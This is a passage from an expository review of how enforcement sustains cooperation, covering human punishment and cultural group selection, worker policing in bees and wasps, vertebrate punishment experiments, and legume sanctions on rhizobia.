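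- Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*, found that rare punishers can spread if the same gene makes them help and punish. If recombination separates the two traits, punishment is likely to invade a population of defectors only when it benefits the punisher directly.
- In their 2010 model, Boyd and colleagues let people punish together, and only when this is cost-effective. A lone punisher then doesn't take on a whole group of defectors.
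- Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, let punishers act only some of the time and let punished free riders start cooperating. In their simulations, punishment then evolved without competition between groups.

Krasnow and colleagues' result is the most serious challenge to the claim that group conflict is necessary, because it relies on the ordinary observation that people change their behaviour after being punished. In their model, a punisher may make up for what it loses by punishing when it gains a cooperative partner.

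Laboratory evidence suggests that costly punishment can develop without long evolutionary timescales. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, published in 2025, followed successive generations of participants in groups of ten. When punishing cost one cent, it declined at first in all four lineages but then became established. Making punishment free didn't always produce the highest earnings, because participants punished so severely that the whole group earned less. This suggests that some cost can improve enforcement by discouraging overuse. The experiment shows how people who already have norms and language learn to punish, but it provides little evidence about how the first punishers survived.

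### Do successful groups replace others or teach them?

Genes for cooperation spread between groups through migration and descent, but customs can also spread by imitation. Cultural group selection is the spread of customs that help groups succeed. Bowles noted that his argument applies more strongly to customs, because groups usually differ more in culture than in genes.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured cultural differences among Kenyan pastoralists, using 49 traits in a sample of 759 people. F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans and territorial sections. With B = 1 and C = 0.2, the minimum τ needed for cooperation to spread is at most 0.62 for competition between the ethnic groups and at least 0.75 for competition between the smaller units. Handley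 and Mathew also found that people cooperated more with members of other groups that were culturally similar to their own, as the theory predicts, though people may also find it easier to cooperate with those who share their language and customs.

Culture could also make the dispute over genetic distances less important. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (2024) simulates people with a heritable capacity to internalise their group's norms. In a typical run, cooperation rose sharply between about the 1,150th and 1,250th generations. By then groups differed greatly in behaviour, while their genetic F_ST remained small.

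Unlike conquest, imitation makes groups more alike when people copy freely from other groups, just as migration does. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) describes two processes that can counter this. People tend to adopt whatever is most common in their own group, and groups punish those who break their norms. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) likewise assumes that people copy strategies more often within their group than outside it. In this model, individuals are tempted to let AI replace their own effort, which reduces the variety of ideas in the group and slows its cultural progress. Selection between groups can then favour using AI to complement human effort, but this depends on a boundary that slows copying between groups, so the mechanism would help little in online communities without one.

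Critics have a point that the term "cultural group selection" is too broad. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a review of friendly relations between groups, describes it as an explanatory framework rather than a mechanism. Conquest, imitation and migration could each spread a successful custom, and evidence that groups differ culturally doesn't show which one did.

Bowles suggested that ancient wars might explain why people's altruism often doesn't extend beyond their own group. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, a 2025 field study of Afrocolombian and Emberá communities in Colombia, found that people favoured their own group although direct hostilities were rare. Only one of the two sites showed evidence that people preferentially exploited outsiders. In-group favouritism can therefore persist without much fighting, so its presence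 today doesn't settle whether war first produced it.

Whether groups acquire rules by conquest or by imitation matters particularly for sharing rules. Winners who replace losers bring both the rule and the cooperators it protects, whereas a group that copies its neighbours' rule keeps its own members, who may mostly be defectors. When Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz ran a variant of their simulations in which nobody could cooperate, sharing rules failed to spread because they burdened the group and had no cooperators to protect.

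## Does enforcement deter cheating in insect colonies, or only undo it?

In several models of human groups, punishment works by changing how people behave afterwards. Honeybee workers instead protect the queen's near-monopoly on reproduction by eating one another's eggs. This destroys a cheat's offspring but leaves the cheat free to lay again, so biologists have asked whether egg-eating also makes workers less likely to lay in the first place.

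### Why workers lay eggs and why other workers eat them

In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs develop into females and unfertilised eggs into males. Workers of most species can't mate but have ovaries, so they can lay eggs that become males. A male gets all his genes from his mother. At each locus, a worker has one gene copy from the queen and one from her father, and passes one of them to her son. If we set her relatedness to her own son at 1, we can calculate her relatedness to other males on the same scale.

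1. A son of the queen matches the worker's maternal copy half the time and never her paternal copy. He is half as related to her as her own son, so his relatedness is 1/2.
2. The son of another worker carries one of his mother's two copies. Half the time it came from the queen, and he is then as related to the worker as a son of the queen, which contributes 1/4.
3. Otherwise it came from his mother's father. It matches the worker's paternal copy if both workers have the same father, which has a probability of 1/k if the queen has k mates. This contributes 1/(2k).

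If k males father equal shares of a queen's daughters, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/4 + 1/(2k). Selection favors removing other workers' eggs when this is less than 1/2, her relatedness to the queen's sons, which happens when k is greater than 2.

| Queen's effective mates (k) | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Does replacing workers' sons with the queen's pay? |
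|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Makes no difference |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |

k is the effective number of mates, which accounts for males fathering unequal shares of the daughters. For example, two males that father 90 and 10 per cent count as 1.2 mates. C. K. Starr proposed the condition in 1984, and Ratnieks confirmed it with a genetic model in 1988. Each worker is most closely related to her own sons however many mates the queen has, so she still gains by laying if her eggs survive.

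### How many eggs survive

Ratnieks and P. K. Visscher tested the prediction in 1989 on the honeybee, whose queens mate with about ten males. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) report in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* that, in the 24 trials across 20 colonies, 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45 per cent) survived for 24 hours, compared with nine of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7 per cent). They measure policing by comparing the two survival rates because many of the queen's eggs also disappeared. A worker's egg was 98.5 per cent less likely to survive than a queen's.

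In undisturbed colonies, workers lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, but genetic markers identified only 37 of 28,980 adult males as workers' sons. Egg-eating therefore undoes almost all reproduction by workers. Whether it also deters them depends on what a worker gives up by laying.

### Why a worker might stop trying

A worker that lays eggs does less work, so the colony raises fewer of her brothers and sisters. If other workers eat nearly all her eggs, she loses those siblings and gains almost no offspring. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) use the term "acquiescence" for the restraint that evolves in response to policing. Selection acts against genes for laying eggs over many generations, so no worker has to learn from losing her own.

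To measure the effect of policing, we need to know how many workers would lay eggs without it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate this in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* for a large colony in which nearly all males are workers' sons. Let e be the number of workers that lay eggs and do no work, w the number that do all the work, and r the relatedness among workers.

1. A worker that switches to laying replaces about 1/e of the males with her own sons. Her relatedness to them is 1 instead of r, so she gains (1 − r)/e.
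2. The colony loses about 1/w of its output of queens and males. Her relatedness to both is r, so she loses 2r/w.
3. The gain and the loss are equal when the share of workers that lay is **(1 − r)/(1 + r)**.

The predicted share of workers that lay eggs is 14 per cent if the queen has one mate (r = 0.75), 33 per cent if she has two, and 54 per cent in the honeybee (r = 0.3). In real honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays eggs.

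Policing lowers these shares, and Wenseleers and colleagues calculate how effective it must be to stop workers from laying altogether. Let S be the survival of a worker's egg relative to a queen's, n the number of workers, and q the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one that a laying worker lays. In a colony where no other worker lays, laying pays only if

**S > (1 + 4r)·q/n**

For the European hornet, with 400 workers, policing has to destroy more than 97.7 per cent of workers' eggs, relative to the queen's, to deter workers from laying. For the honeybee, with 35,000 workers and q = 25, the threshold is 99.8 per cent. Large colonies need stricter policing because each worker's labour matters less to the colony.

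The measured effectiveness of enforcement in the honeybee, about 98.5 per cent, falls short of this threshold. At that figure, the model predicts that nearly half the workers should lay, far more than actually do. The value of q may explain the gap. About 25 workers in a colony of 35,000 have active ovaries, and they lay about 7 per cent of the male eggs, which suggests that q is closer to 300. The threshold then falls to about 98 per cent, just below the measured effectiveness. The model can therefore account for the honeybee, but only with a value of q quite different from the published one.

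### Ten species compared

Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested the theory on the honeybee and nine wasps, the ten species with suitable data. They dissected workers or used earlier dissections, and counted a worker as reproductive if her largest egg cell was at least half the size of a mature egg.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Who polices | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, queen absent |
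|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | Workers | 0.07% | 36% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | Workers | 1.6% | 32% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | Workers | 1.0% | 30% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | Both | 9.2% | 20% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87% | Both | 12% | 12% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | Workers | 2.8% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | Both | 9.3% | 14% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 93% | Queen | 5.7% | 11% |
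| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | Both | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41% | Both | 32% | 26% |

Wenseleers and Ratnieks found that fewer workers reproduced in species with more effective policing (a correlation of −0.94), even after allowing for the species' shared ancestry. With a queen present, more workers reproduced in species whose workers were more closely related (+0.82), the opposite of what voluntary restraint would predict. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, closer relatives did show more restraint (−0.79). Wenseleers and Ratnieks conclude that relatedness probably had to be high for workers to evolve, but that sanctions now do most to limit selfishness.

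The table also suggests that policing deters workers from laying only when it is nearly perfect. In the four species that destroy at least 98 per cent of workers' eggs, far fewer workers reproduce when the queen is present than when she is absent. Norwegian wasps destroy 94 per cent, yet as many of their workers have active ovaries with a queen as without one. The same is true of Saxon wasps. The model predicts this pattern, because laying remains worthwhile until very few eggs survive.

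Ten species, nine of them from one wasp family, are a small sample. Policing is also less effective where relatedness is higher, so the effects of policing and relatedness are hard to separate. Still, the main effect is large and is the one the theory predicted.

### When killing does not deter

Policing can also affect whether a larva becomes a queen or a worker. In most bees, the workers that feed the larvae decide this. A honeybee larva in a worker cell gets too little food to become a queen, and only about one female in 10,000 becomes one. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about half would become queens if the larvae could choose.

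*Melipona* stingless bees rear queens and workers in identical sealed cells with similar amounts of food. Between 5 and 14 per cent of the females become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year, and workers soon kill the rest. The killing doesn't deter larvae from becoming queens, because every queen comes from the same kind of cell, so workers can't single out the cheats and no young queen is at a disadvantage to the others.

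Another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, rears normal queens in large cells, but some females in worker cells develop into dwarf queens. Workers kill most of these dwarfs. Dwarfs make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but head only 22 per cent of colonies, so a dwarf's chance of success is about 4.6 per cent of a normal queen's. Only 0.6 per cent of females in worker cells become dwarfs. Dwarfs also lay fewer eggs, so policing may not be the only deterrent. To deter cheating, a penalty has to fall more heavily on cheats than on other individuals, so the relative survival of eggs matters more than the number destroyed.

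Some workers evade policing. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs in the colonies of another subspecies, whose workers don't remove them, and Asian dwarf honeybee workers lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that eats their eggs. Ågren and colleagues report that honeybee lineages whose eggs escape policing can cause whole colonies to collapse.

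### Other explanations for egg-eating

Ratnieks and Wenseleers consider it disproven that honeybee workers eat other workers' eggs because many are dead or unlikely to hatch. They note that workers don't remove dead eggs laid by the queen, and that queenless colonies raise large batches of workers' sons. An experiment in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that egg recognition plays a role. In queenless groups of workers, only 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived a day at first. After nine weeks of exposure to such eggs, 77 per cent did, compared with 24 per cent in groups exposed to queen-laid eggs. Poor egg quality alone can't easily explain such a large effect of experience.

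Another possibility is that the queen suppresses her workers directly. She eats their eggs in many species with small colonies, and in the median wasp she does all the policing. Removing her takes away both her influence and the policing, so the last two columns of the table can't separate their effects. But in the four species with the fewest reproductive workers, only workers police, so the queen's egg-eating can't explain the restraint there.

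The more serious dispute is whether relatedness explains policing at all. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) argued that biologists had neglected the colony's loss when workers reproduce. It compared 50 species and found no effect of relatedness on the share of males that were workers' sons. A later analysis of more than 100 species by Wenseleers and Ratnieks did find an effect. Across 90 of those species, workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* estimates that workers' sons make up about 85 per cent of males in that species, where relatedness gives workers no reason to police.

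The later comparison is stronger, but parentage is only indirect evidence of policing. If all males are the queen's sons, workers may be eating one another's eggs or not laying any. Comparing colonies of one species would avoid many of the differences between species. Kevin Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that Saxon wasp workers policed more when their queen had mated more than once, but they studied only nine colonies. A 2011 study led by Bonckaert found no such difference.

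### How much does colony efficiency matter?

Biologists have found worker policing in every studied species with multiply mated queens, but also in about 20 per cent of those with singly mated queens, such as the European hornet. Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, object that biologists count the multiply mated species as support for the relatedness theory and explain the singly mated ones by other benefits. Ratnieks had already included such benefits in his 1988 model. He found that policing could spread under single mating if it made colonies more productive, and could fail under triple mating if it made them less productive, though he thought the latter unlikely because workers recover some energy from the eggs they eat.

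Olejarz and colleagues derive exact conditions for a policing gene of any effect size. Efficiency here means the rate at which a colony produces new queens and males.

- With one mate, suppose that 99 per cent of males are the queen's sons when half the workers police, and all of them are when every worker does. Policing can then spread if it raises efficiency by 0.1 per cent in the first case and 0.31 per cent in the second.
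- With two mates, a rare policing gene spreads if colonies in which half the workers police are even slightly more efficient than those with none.
- With three mates, suppose that 98 per cent of males are the queen's sons when a third of workers police, and 99 per cent when half do. Policing then fails if it lowers efficiency by 0.1 and 0.21 per cent.

If efficiency first falls and then rises as more workers police, the policing gene can even spread when queens mate once but not when they mate twice. Olejarz and colleagues conclude that the relatedness argument is not robust, and that real policing is unlikely to leave efficiency exactly unchanged.

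That sensitivity comes partly from their examples, in which half the workers already remove almost all workers' eggs. The other half can then do little to change whose sons the colony raises, so a tiny change in efficiency can outweigh the effect of relatedness. If instead 75 per cent of males were the queen's sons when half the workers police, and efficiency rose in proportion to the number of police, their formula for one mate would require a gain in efficiency of almost 7 per cent. Which case is more realistic depends on how quickly a few police can clear a colony of eggs. Olejarz and colleagues point out that reliable measurements of how policing affects efficiency are scarce, so their criticism shows that the mating-number rule can fail but not how often it does.

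### Punishment in vertebrates

For animals other than insects, the evidence comes mostly from experiments on single species and is harder to interpret. Riehl and Frederickson (2016), in *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies*, note that cheats can undermine cooperation only if they have higher fitness than cooperators. An idle helper may be hungry or weak rather than cheating.

Clutton-Brock and Parker's standard definition of punishment is also demanding. As *Punishment* explains, it requires the punisher to temporarily lose something to harm a cheat, and the cheat then to cooperate more with the punisher. Egg-eating doesn't meet the second requirement, since it can lead workers to evolve restraint over generations without changing any individual's behaviour. Some vertebrate enforcement doesn't either. A pregnant dominant meerkat attacks and temporarily drives out a pregnant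 subordinate, who usually loses her litter as a result. This undoes her attempt to breed, much as egg-eating undoes a worker's.

Other cases look more like punishment. Breeding male superb fairy-wrens punished birds that experimenters had prevented from helping at the nest. In the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher*, subordinates help to care for the dominant pair's young, and those that don't help may lose their place in the group. But Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, warn that earlier experiments couldn't separate punishment from general disruption of the group. When they manipulated two kinds of help independently, they found two different mechanisms. Zöttl, Schreier and Taborsky (2023), in *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders*, still called it unclear whether cooperative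 breeders use punishment to enforce costly help.

*No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females did not punish partners that had been absent from nursing, at least within 4 or even 12 hours. The paper notes that there are few examples of punishment stabilising shared care of young, and a growing list of species where it seems to play no role. It suggests that punishment evolves more easily in groups with a strong dominance hierarchy, where the punisher faces little risk of retaliation.

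Rare punishment doesn't prove that enforcement is weak, however, because a threat can work without being carried out (Cant 2010, *The role of threats in animal cooperation*). Experiments suggest that hidden threats promote cooperation in some animals but appear to be ineffective in others. To tell a successful threat from no threat, researchers have to make an animal cheat and see what happens. They have done this in far too few vertebrate species for a comparison like that of the ten insects.

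### Is enforcement central to cooperation?

Ågren and colleagues argue that enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation, at every level from genomes to partnerships between species. They count a behaviour as enforcement if it evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. They modelled several specific systems, including early replicating molecules and insect colonies. In every model, enforcement evolved under a wide range of conditions, although a high cost could prevent it or make it less effective.

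Their survey of examples is less conclusive, because it covers only systems in which biologists have looked for enforcement. They acknowledge this, but argue that effective enforcement is easy to overlook because it leaves little cheating to observe. That is plausible for honeybees, where fewer than one worker in 1,000 lays eggs. It also means that an absence of cheating can't count as evidence for enforcement until someone removes the enforcement or introduces a cheat.

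The definition is also disputed. Engelhardt and Taborsky agreed that enforcement is central but objected to using the word so broadly and to combining behaviour that helps a partner with behaviour that harms it. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) replied that they found no merit in either point. But they accept that some worker policing, their best insect example, may be a by-product of competition between workers. Such policing would not count as enforcement in their strict sense, though it would still make the colony more cooperative.

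Enforcement also seems to matter more for maintaining insect societies than for starting them. Ågren and colleagues note that a physically distinct worker caste appears to have evolved only in species whose queens mated with one male, which made workers close relatives. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence that parental coercion played a significant role in the origin of these societies. Both parents and siblings would benefit from forcing offspring to help, and offspring that rear full siblings would have no reason to resist. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think such societies would be more common if coercion had been enough to start them.

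## When does a host gain by penalising an uncooperative partner?

Honeybee workers that eat other workers' eggs gain because the colony raises closer relatives instead. Enforcement between species can't work this way because the partners aren't related. Legumes such as peas, beans and soybeans still treat some of the bacteria in their roots worse than others.

Rhizobia are soil bacteria that can fix nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia, which plants can use. They enter a legume's roots, and the plant grows small swellings, called nodules, around them. The plant supplies the rhizobia with carbon compounds and receives ammonia in return. When a nodule ages and breaks down, it releases rhizobia into the soil, where they can infect other plants.

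Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could use to reproduce. Several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that fixes less keeps all the energy it saves, while the plant's slower growth harms every strain.

### Why fixing needs a penalty

Stuart West, Toby Kiers, Ellen Simms and Ford Denison modelled this problem in 2002 and concluded that rhizobia evolve to fix an appreciable amount of nitrogen only if plants send more resources to the nodules that fix more. Biologists call this difference in treatment a host sanction. A simplified calculation, in the form of Frank's pasture model, shows why sanctions matter.

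1. A strain puts a share y of its resources into fixing nitrogen and the rest, 1 − y, into reproduction.
2. The plant's growth, and so the carbon it can send to its nodules, is proportional to Y, the average of y across all its nodules.
3. A nodule with one strain receives (y/Y)^σ times as much carbon as an average nodule. If σ is 0, all nodules receive the same. If σ is 1, each receives carbon in proportion to what it fixes.

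A strain's fitness is therefore

**w = (1 − y)·Y·(y/Y)^σ**

and y settles where y/(1 − y) = r + σ(1 − r). Here r is relatedness among the rhizobia on a plant, which is 1/10 if ten strains are equally common.

| Strains sharing the plant | Share spent on fixing, no sanctions (σ = 0) | Moderate sanctions (σ = 0.5) | Full sanctions (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 43% | 50% |
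| 10 | 9% | 35% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 34% | 50% |

Without sanctions, one of ten strains gets back only a tenth of any growth it adds to the host, but under full sanctions the number of strains no longer matters. The strains still compete, unlike the members of a completely policed group in Frank's model, but a strain now gets more carbon than its rivals by fixing more nitrogen.

### What soybeans withhold

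Kiers, Rousseau, West and Denison tested for sanctions in 2003. Strains that fix little nitrogen may differ from good fixers in many other ways, so they used one good strain and varied the air around its nodules. Some nodules got ordinary air, which is about 80 per cent nitrogen. Others got a mixture in which argon replaced almost all the nitrogen, which cut fixation to an estimated 1 per cent of normal.

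They applied the gas to whole soybean plants, to half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules for ten days. At all three scales, rhizobia that couldn't fix nitrogen grew to smaller numbers, and their reproductive success fell by about half. Rhizobia that had fixed nitrogen normally also survived better during five months in sand. The two smaller scales matter most because the same plant carried both kinds of nodule, so a general shortage of nitrogen in the plant can't explain the difference.

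The plants seem to have withheld oxygen. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules let in less oxygen and had less inside them. If the plants had cut the carbon supply enough to slow the bacteria's respiration, oxygen inside the nodules would have risen. The bacteria themselves are unlikely to have been short of nitrogen, since the experimenters calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in ten days.

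Whether losing half their offspring would deter cheats depends on how much they save by not fixing nitrogen. If fixing uses 30 per cent of a strain's resources, the fixer has a fitness of 0.7 and the penalised non-fixer 0.5, so fixing wins. If fixing uses 60 per cent, the fixer's fitness falls to 0.4, and non-fixers spread despite the penalty. The experiment couldn't measure this saving. According to *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* (Oono, Muller and colleagues, 2020), the enzyme that fixes nitrogen keeps using energy when the gas is missing, so the treated bacteria may have had little or no extra energy for reproduction.

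### Why the plant need not rely on its neighbours

West, Kiers and colleagues showed in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, another 2002 model, that a plant can gain directly from imposing sanctions. If one nodule returns 10 units of ammonia for each unit of carbon and another returns 3, a plant that moves a unit of carbon from the second to the first gains 7 units of ammonia in the same season. A neighbour that treats all nodules alike gains none of it. Second-order free riders, which leave enforcement to others, therefore do worse than enforcers as long as checking the nodules uses less of the plant's resources than it saves.

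Sanctions also have a slower benefit that all plants share. Poor nodules release fewer rhizobia, so the next plants to grow in that soil meet better strains, whether or not they impose sanctions themselves. If this were the only benefit, sanctions would be much harder to explain.

Frank separates these two kinds of benefit in his model of domestication, in which a powerful host controls the symbionts, or partner organisms, living inside it. Symbionts that compete to get into the host's offspring may damage the host, for example by moving to places from which they can spread. A host that blocks this movement is healthier at once. A host may also remove the reward for competing by passing on symbionts at random. The symbionts then gradually evolve to compete less, and perhaps to use the freed resources to help the host. The host that first randomises transmission gains nothing directly, because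 the improvement comes only after many symbiont generations.

Suppose this kind of control lowers a host's fitness by 2 per cent and eventually yields symbionts that raise the fitness of every host in the area by 10 per cent. Hosts without the control gene then do better than those with it. By the group form of Hamilton's rule, rB > C, control spreads only if r, the relatedness among hosts that share those symbionts, exceeds 0.2. Frank therefore suggests that related hosts would have to share symbionts for some time and compete with other such groups. Sanctions on nodules avoid this condition because the plant recovers its carbon straight away.

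A plant benefits directly from sanctions only while some poor strains remain. If sanctions eliminated them all, a plant that distinguished between nodules would do no better than one that didn't, and mutations could gradually destroy that ability. El Mouden and colleagues found the same limit on policing, which can't stay complete once there is no competition left to suppress.

### Penalties that depend on the alternatives

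Rhizobium strains that fix no nitrogen are rare in the field, but intermediate ones are common. Westhoek, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional sanctioning in a legume-Rhizobium mutualism*, therefore gave peas an intermediate strain that fixed about 30 per cent as much nitrogen as the best strain but was otherwise genetically the same. The intermediate strain's nodules grew large and healthy when the only other strain fixed nothing, but stayed small and white when the plant also had the best strain. In that case, the plant cut the nodules' carbon supply before any difference in size appeared, and the nodules ended up with fewer living bacteria.

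The plant probably compares a signal of nitrogen from each nodule with a signal of its overall supply. This saves carbon, since a mediocre nodule is worth keeping if the plant has nothing better, but it also means that a mediocre strain faces no penalty where better strains are absent. The formula's y/Y is also relative, yet nitrogen fixation still increases under it because the slightest improvement brings more carbon. Real plants may not respond to such small differences.

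Experimental results differ on how finely plants discriminate. Kiers (2006) used the gas method to hold soybean rhizobia at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100 per cent of their potential, and bacterial fitness rose with fixation. But *Managing Friends and Foes*, a 2024 study of wild and domesticated peas, found that discrimination depended heavily on whether a plant had both strains to choose between. With one strain per plant, fixing nodules were 21 per cent larger than non-fixing ones. With both strains on the same plant, fixing nodules were 35 per cent larger than in single-strain plants and non-fixing nodules were 20 per cent smaller, so the fixing nodules were about twice the size of the non-fixing ones.

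Crop breeding may have weakened plants' ability to discriminate against poor nitrogen fixers. *Modern soybeans cheated by lousy fixers*, a blog post about agricultural research, reports that today's soybeans discriminate poorly. That would make sense if breeders selected plants in fertilised fields, where a plant loses little by feeding a poor nodule.

### When nitrogen is cheap

West and colleagues' models predict that soil nitrogen should hardly affect the evolution of fixation, but they assume that plants keep penalising moderately poor strains when they can get nitrogen elsewhere. Oono and colleagues tested this assumption on common beans by dividing each plant's roots in two and comparing an ordinary strain with a mutant that fixes more nitrogen for the energy it uses. The ordinary strain stores some of its carbon as PHB, a fatty compound that can help a bacterium survive and reproduce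 later and that the mutant can't make. The ordinary strain is a plausible cheat because it stores carbon for itself that the mutant uses to fix nitrogen.

Adding nitrate, a common fertiliser, removed the difference in nodule size between the strains. It also reduced the PHB that the ordinary strain stored, so that strain may have lost its advantage as well as its penalty. Without nitrate, the ordinary strain stored more PHB when the better strain was also present, and this extra PHB might make up for its smaller nodules. Finding out which strain gained overall would require counting the descendants of both.

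Kiers had reported the opposite effect in soybeans, where nitrate made sanctions more severe. Oono and colleagues describe those results instead as a proportional fall in the fitness of both good and poor nodules, and they point out that the gas method doesn't give bacteria the benefits of cheating. The effect of fertiliser on sanctions is therefore unsettled and may differ between crops.

### Hiding among better strains

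A poor strain can also avoid a penalty by sharing a nodule with a good one. Mixed nodules can make up more than 20 per cent of the total, and *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a 2007 conference abstract, reports that they are common in wild lupines.

In the calculation above, suppose that a nodule's carbon depends on the average fixation of the strains in it. A strain that fills half of a nodule then has half as much effect on that carbon as it would if it filled the whole nodule. Even with full sanctions, the share of resources spent on fixing falls from 50 to 33 per cent if every nodule is split equally between two strains, and to 47 per cent if only a fifth of nodules are. Mixing at the levels biologists have measured should therefore weaken sanctions only a little, unless cheats are unusually likely to be in mixed nodules.

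In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) studied mixed nodules. In peas, some rhizobia swell into bacteroids, which fix nitrogen but can no longer reproduce. The rest stay small and can return to the soil. The researchers marked a fixing strain and a non-fixing strain with different fluorescent colours and counted both types of cell 28 days after infection.

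| Nodule contains | Bacteroids | Size of reproductive bacteria | Number of reproductive bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing strain only | Most | Largest | Lower |
| Both strains | Intermediate | Small | Lower |
| Non-fixing strain only | Fewest | Small | Highest |

The plants penalised mixed nodules as a whole. Bacteroids of the two strains were about equally common in them, and the plant cells holding them broke down at the same time. Underwood and colleagues conclude that hiding in a mixed nodule is not very effective, because plants penalise nodules with many non-fixers. That argument doesn't cover a strain that stays a small minority in each nodule. They also found that reproductive non-fixers outnumbered reproductive fixers inside mixed nodules. In Price equation terms, sanctions act between nodules while non-fixers still gain within them.

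The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on when the bacteria are counted. At 28 days, the non-fixing nodules held the most reproductive bacteria, which made cheating look beneficial. Westhoek and colleagues had earlier found that the number of living bacteria in penalised nodules collapsed by 56 days.

Plants of other species may penalise individual cells. Experiments on a mimosa and on two relatives of clover found that cells holding the poor strain broke down early, but a soybean experiment found no difference in the cells' metabolism. The evidence conflicts even for peas, since *Managing Friends and Foes* reports that they impose sanctions within nodules, and that these sanctions weaken when aphids attack the plant. In peas, a penalty on single cells would fall on bacteroids, which leave no descendants, so only a penalty on the whole nodule can affect which strain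 spreads.

### Are there any real cheats?

A strain that gives a plant little nitrogen may simply be defective. It is a cheat only if it gains fitness by fixing less nitrogen, and Oono and colleagues note that many poor strains have lower fitness. Such strains rarely become common enough to threaten cooperation, even without sanctions.

*Competition, Nodule Occupancy, and Persistence of Inoculant Strains*, a 2021 review, reports that poor fixers that are better competitors often gain ground on good ones. It also cites mutants that couldn't fix but were otherwise nearly identical to their parent strain, and these formed nodules about as well as the parent did. The advantage of successful poor fixers in forming nodules therefore probably comes from other genes. Fixing less may not be what makes them successful, so their success isn't quite evidence of cheating.

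The PHB-storing strain is a better candidate for a cheat, because the carbon it diverts from nitrogen fixation has a known use. The extra non-fixers in mixed pea nodules are also candidates, though Underwood and colleagues don't know why they multiply. Neither experiment followed the bacteria back into the soil and on to new plants, where a cheat's fitness would show.

### Sanctions, partner choice or ordinary thrift?

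Partner choice means that a host takes up good partners in preference to poor ones before the partnership starts. Peas choose in the sense that an exchange of chemical signals restricts them to a narrow set of rhizobia, as *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (2026) describes. But the signals can't indicate how much nitrogen a strain will fix. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) reports an experiment that disabled fixation in a good strain and left its other genes unchanged. Peas formed nodules with the two versions without discriminating between them. A new non-fixing mutant can therefore enter the roots, and the host can hold it back only by how it treats it after infection.

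That treatment might only reflect a plant sending carbon wherever nitrogen comes from. In the 2003 experiment, soybeans also grew heavier roots on the side that was fixing nitrogen. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, a 2020 review, describes it as unclear whether plants actively penalise poor nodules. One split-root experiment with a non-fixing soybean strain found no difference in the number of living bacteria, and so no sign of a penalty.

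The oxygen result is the strongest evidence for a specific response. When soil nitrogen is scarce, nodules normally let in more oxygen, but nodules that stopped fixing nitrogen let in less. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) also reports that sanctioned nodules of a small relative of alfalfa contain fewer of the proteins that support the partnership and more of those used in defence. But heavy fertilising also altered nodules that held normal rhizobia, so part of the response may be a general shutdown of nodules the plant doesn't need.

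Whether the plant is punishing cheats or just saving resources makes no difference to the bacteria, since σ measures only how closely a nodule's carbon supply follows its nitrogen fixation. Akçay and Simms (2011), in *Negotiation, sanctions and context dependency in the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, found that better treatment of cooperative rhizobia can arise from the chemical exchange between a plant and its nodules. The distinction matters more for predicting when sanctions fail. If they are a by-product of the plant saving resources, they should weaken whenever carbon or nitrogen is easy for the plant to obtain, regardless of how many cheats are in the soil.

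### Fungi that can trade elsewhere

Most land plants also exchange carbon for phosphorus with mycorrhizal fungi, which grow into the plants' roots. In a separate article on these fungi, Kiers (2006) lists other ways partnerships between species can stay cooperative. Aphids, for example, pass their bacteria on to their offspring, which ties the bacteria's success to their host's. Plants don't pass mycorrhizal fungi on through their seeds, and several fungi usually share a root.

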